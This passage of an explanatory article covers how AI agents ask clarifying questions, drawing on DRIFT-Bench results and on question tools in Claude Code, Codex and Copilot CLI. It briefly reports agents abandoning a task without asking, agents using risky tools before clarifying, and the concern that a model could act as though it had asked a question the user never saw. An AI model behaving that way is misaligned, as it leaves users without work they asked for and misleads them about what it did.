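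None of these studies compares the forms in the first table across all the types of gap. The pairing of forms with gaps rests mainly on what the user can be expected to know, with some support from experiments on simulated users. In Tsaknakis and colleagues' summarisation task, for example, having simulated users react to drafts worked better than having them answer questions.

### Asking in DRIFT-Bench

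DRIFT-Bench is a partial test because its agents could choose between several kinds of question. Bao and colleagues started with 200 tasks on databases and a Linux operating system and 150 tasks that call web services through APIs, which let one program use another. At least two of three reference models had solved each task with complete instructions. Language models then introduced one of four faults into the instructions: an irrelevant addition (intention), a false assumption (premise), missing information (parameter) or unclear wording (expression).

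Seven models attempted the complete instructions, the faulty ones without any way to ask, and the faulty ones with five clarification actions:

- Ask for a parameter, e.g., "Which directory should I search in?"
- Disambiguate, by listing the possible meanings for the user to choose from.
- Propose a solution, by pointing out a problem and suggesting a way around it.
- Confirm a risk, with a yes/no question before a dangerous operation.
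- Report a blocker, by stating an obstacle without suggesting a solution.

The first two are the forms recommended above for missing parameters and ambiguity. Bao and colleagues pair them with parameter and expression faults for much the same reasons. None of the five is designed to compare finished results or show drafts.

The next table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the seven models. The paper has two sets of results, which differ on GPT-5.2, and the table uses the more detailed set. With complete instructions, the averages were 84.2% on the databases and operating system and 69.7% on the APIs.

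| Fault | Databases and operating system: no asking → asking | APIs: no asking → asking |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | 47.6 → 56.5 | 56.4 → 38.2 |
| Premise | 49.9 → 59.3 | 45.2 → 29.3 |
| Parameter | 41.2 → 60.3 | 54.7 → 33.0 |
| Expression | 45.8 → 61.2 | 64.0 → 38.9 |

Without clarification, the models lost 41% to 50% of their success rate to the faults on databases and the operating system, and missing parameters caused the largest loss. On APIs, the average loss ranged from 13% for unclear wording to 34% for false premises.

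On database and operating system tasks, letting the agent ask questions recovered about 44% of the loss from missing parameters, 40% from unclear wording, 28% from false premises and 24% from faults of intention. We would expect this order from the pairing, because the user knows the missing date or the intended meaning of a word, and the agent had a specific action for requesting each. When the fault is one of intention, such as an irrelevant remark about technology stocks, there is nothing to ask about. Much of the 24% came from one model, Llama 4, which gained 27 points while the other six models averaged about 6.

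This support is still indirect, because the results are broken down by fault and not by the action the agent chose. They don't show whether disambiguating an unclear word worked better than asking about it openly. At least in the operating-system tasks, the prompt that introduced the clarification actions also told agents to write down the question they thought the user truly wanted to ask, and that instruction alone could have helped. The simulated users also made clarification easier, because they knew the original instruction and could steer the agent towards it.

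Asking relevant questions didn't guarantee a good result. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked three about what "most significant result" meant and received answers, but still failed because its script contained elementary errors.

### Why asking hurt on APIs

Bao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two settings to what an agent can inspect. It can list the files in an operating system or look at the columns of a database table, and connect the user's answer to what it finds. With an API, the agent can't see the internal state, so it has only the documentation and the replies to its calls. The researchers suspect that a longer conversation, on top of long API descriptions, distracts the agent from filling in the arguments correctly.

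They also compare individual runs with and without the clarification actions. In one task, the agent formatted its first call correctly when it couldn't ask questions, but repeatedly produced invalid calls with missing quotation marks and mismatched braces when it could. In another task, a service returned no results. The agent that couldn't ask moved on to the next part of the task and succeeded. The agent that could ask gave up at once without asking the user anything, so the harm came from having the option to ask.

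Three models account for most of the drop on APIs, which the paper describes as universal. With the clarification actions, success rates were 2% to 7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4, and 18% to 37% for Qwen3. The other four models, GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek v3.2, changed by an average of −2.3 points for intention, +1.5 for premise, −0.2 for parameter and −2.9 for expression. These changes are well within the variation between trials. The rates near zero look more like a result of broken formatting than of confusion over users' answers, although comparing a few runs can't establish the cause.

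On API tasks, asking clarifying questions neither helped nor hurt these four models much, even when a parameter was missing. A builder who adds a question tool should rerun the agent on complete requests to check that its other tool calls still work.

Agents that could ask for clarification also didn't always do so in time. On database and operating-system tasks with a risky tool available, agents avoided using the tool before an effective clarification in only about 29% of cases with a false premise or a missing parameter. They did so in nearly 60% of cases with a fault of intention.

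### Users who answer differently

The simulated users had five temperaments, based on a framework of decision-making styles. Average success over the seven models was as follows.

| Temperament | How the user responds | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Decides quickly and on impulse | 70.1% |
| Intuitive | Answers vaguely, from gut feeling | 69.8% |
| Rational | Answers precisely and wants complete information | 67.3% |
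| Dependent | Relies on the agent's suggestions | 65.1% |
| Avoidant | Hesitates to give details and keeps options open | 56.6% |

GLM-4.7's average here is higher than its success rate for any single fault, so the two sets of figures evidently cover different runs. The order still shows that vague users did no worse than precise ones, and that the only large drop came from users who withheld information. Two human annotators agreed on a user's temperament in 81% of a sample of 198 responses. That supports the labels, but it doesn't show that real people behave this way.

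The form of the question may matter most with avoidant users. Accepting a proposed default or picking from a list takes less effort than composing an answer, so these users might respond to "I suggest seven years" but put off "How many years?" Dependent users will tend to accept whatever the agent suggests, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what they want. DRIFT-Bench doesn't test either idea.

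### Questions that go wrong

Even when a question has the right form, a common mistake is to bundle several questions into it, as in "Should I delete the records from before 2020, keep a backup and send Sam the totals?" If the user replies "Yes, totals are fine", it is unclear whether they also agreed to the date and the backup. Each choice needs its own answer, but separate questions can appear together on one screen if none depends on the answer to another. The question about the cut-off date, for example, should wait until the user has said whether to delete the records at all.

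A list of choices can also leave out the right answer. A user who wants the old records archived, but is offered only "delete" or "correct", may pick the closer option. Such omissions are likely to be common, since models tend to miss possible readings of a request, as they did in Hu and colleagues' test of database questions. A free-text "Other" option helps, but only if the user realises that the list is incomplete.

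Users can't always answer an agent's questions. Someone who has never seen the tool's schema won't understand "Should `date_field` be `created` or `last_contact`?" but could easily answer "Should I count from when we opened the record or from when we last heard from the client?" Rewording doesn't help if the user lacks the fact, for instance when only the accounts team knows which disputes are still open. The agent should then ask who would know. If the user hasn't decided what they want, the agent should offer drafts instead of asking.

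The last mistake is to ask something the agent could find out for itself. If there is only one database, asking "Which database are the client records in?" wastes the user's time. Every question interrupts the user's work, so the agent should search first.

### How current agents put questions to users

Developers of coding agents have built several of these precautions into their products. Their documents describe what the agents are meant to do but report few measurements.

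Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool called AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's documentation, each call can contain one to four questions, and each question has two to four options and can allow more than one selection. Because the options won't always cover what the user wants, Anthropic advises developers who build their own interface to add an "Other" choice for typed answers. Each question gets its own answer, which avoids the bundling problem. An option can also include a visual preview, such as a page layout, so users can compare concrete results.

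Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes how the tool came about. Claude could already ask questions in plain text, but answering them seemed to take users too long. The developers first had Claude submit questions together with its plan. This confused Claude, and a user's answers could have contradicted the plan. They then told Claude to write its questions in a fixed text format, but it sometimes added sentences, dropped options or abandoned the format. A separate tool that displays the questions and stops the agent until the user replies worked better.

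OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has had instructions that come close to matching the type of question to the type of gap. *Improve plan mode prompt*, a change preserved in a public copy of the Codex code, divides unknowns into preferences and facts the agent could discover. The agent must search for discoverable facts before asking about them. It may ask if it finds several plausible candidates or none, and should then name any candidates and recommend one. It should ask about preferences early, offering two to four mutually exclusive options with a recommended default.

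The first rule covers referential ambiguity and many missing parameters, and the second covers unstated preferences. The same instructions also told the agent to send about four to ten questions at a time. A later change, *plan prompt*, replaced this with a rule to ask only about important assumptions, decisions that materially change the plan, and information the agent can't find without altering anything.

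One version of these instructions, in *Change the prompt for planning and reasoning effort*, tells the agent to suggest a sensible default rather than ask an open-ended question, and to treat the suggestion as accepted if the user doesn't react. That is reasonable for the layout of a summary, but with a cut-off date, the agent could delete 1,240 records because the user overlooked a line of text. A revision of the Codex interface, described in *Agent IDE*, added "Other/None" answers, room for notes, and a confirmation step when the user leaves questions unanswered.

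Both companies' tools ask most of their questions while the agent is planning, before it changes anything. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, does the same. GitHub (2026) describes a planning mode in which the agent uses a tool called `ask_user` to confirm assumptions about a feature's scope and get the user's view on design decisions.

Multiple-choice questions suit ambiguity and preferences better than unformed goals, since the agent must already know the main possibilities to offer a short list. OpenAI's *Best practices* suggests that users with only a rough idea ask Codex to interview them, challenge their assumptions and turn the idea into something concrete before it writes any code. Users must then recognise for themselves that their goal is unformed. An interview of only direct questions could also run into the difficulty described above, so the agent should include drafts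 once it has something to show.

The interface also limits which forms of question an agent can use. In the blog post *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, Vaughan (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can't include images in the questions it asks through Codex, so it has to describe any visual comparison in words. The question tool may also be missing in automated sessions. Codex's instructions now require the model to check that the tool is available, because otherwise it could act as though it had asked a question that the user would never see.
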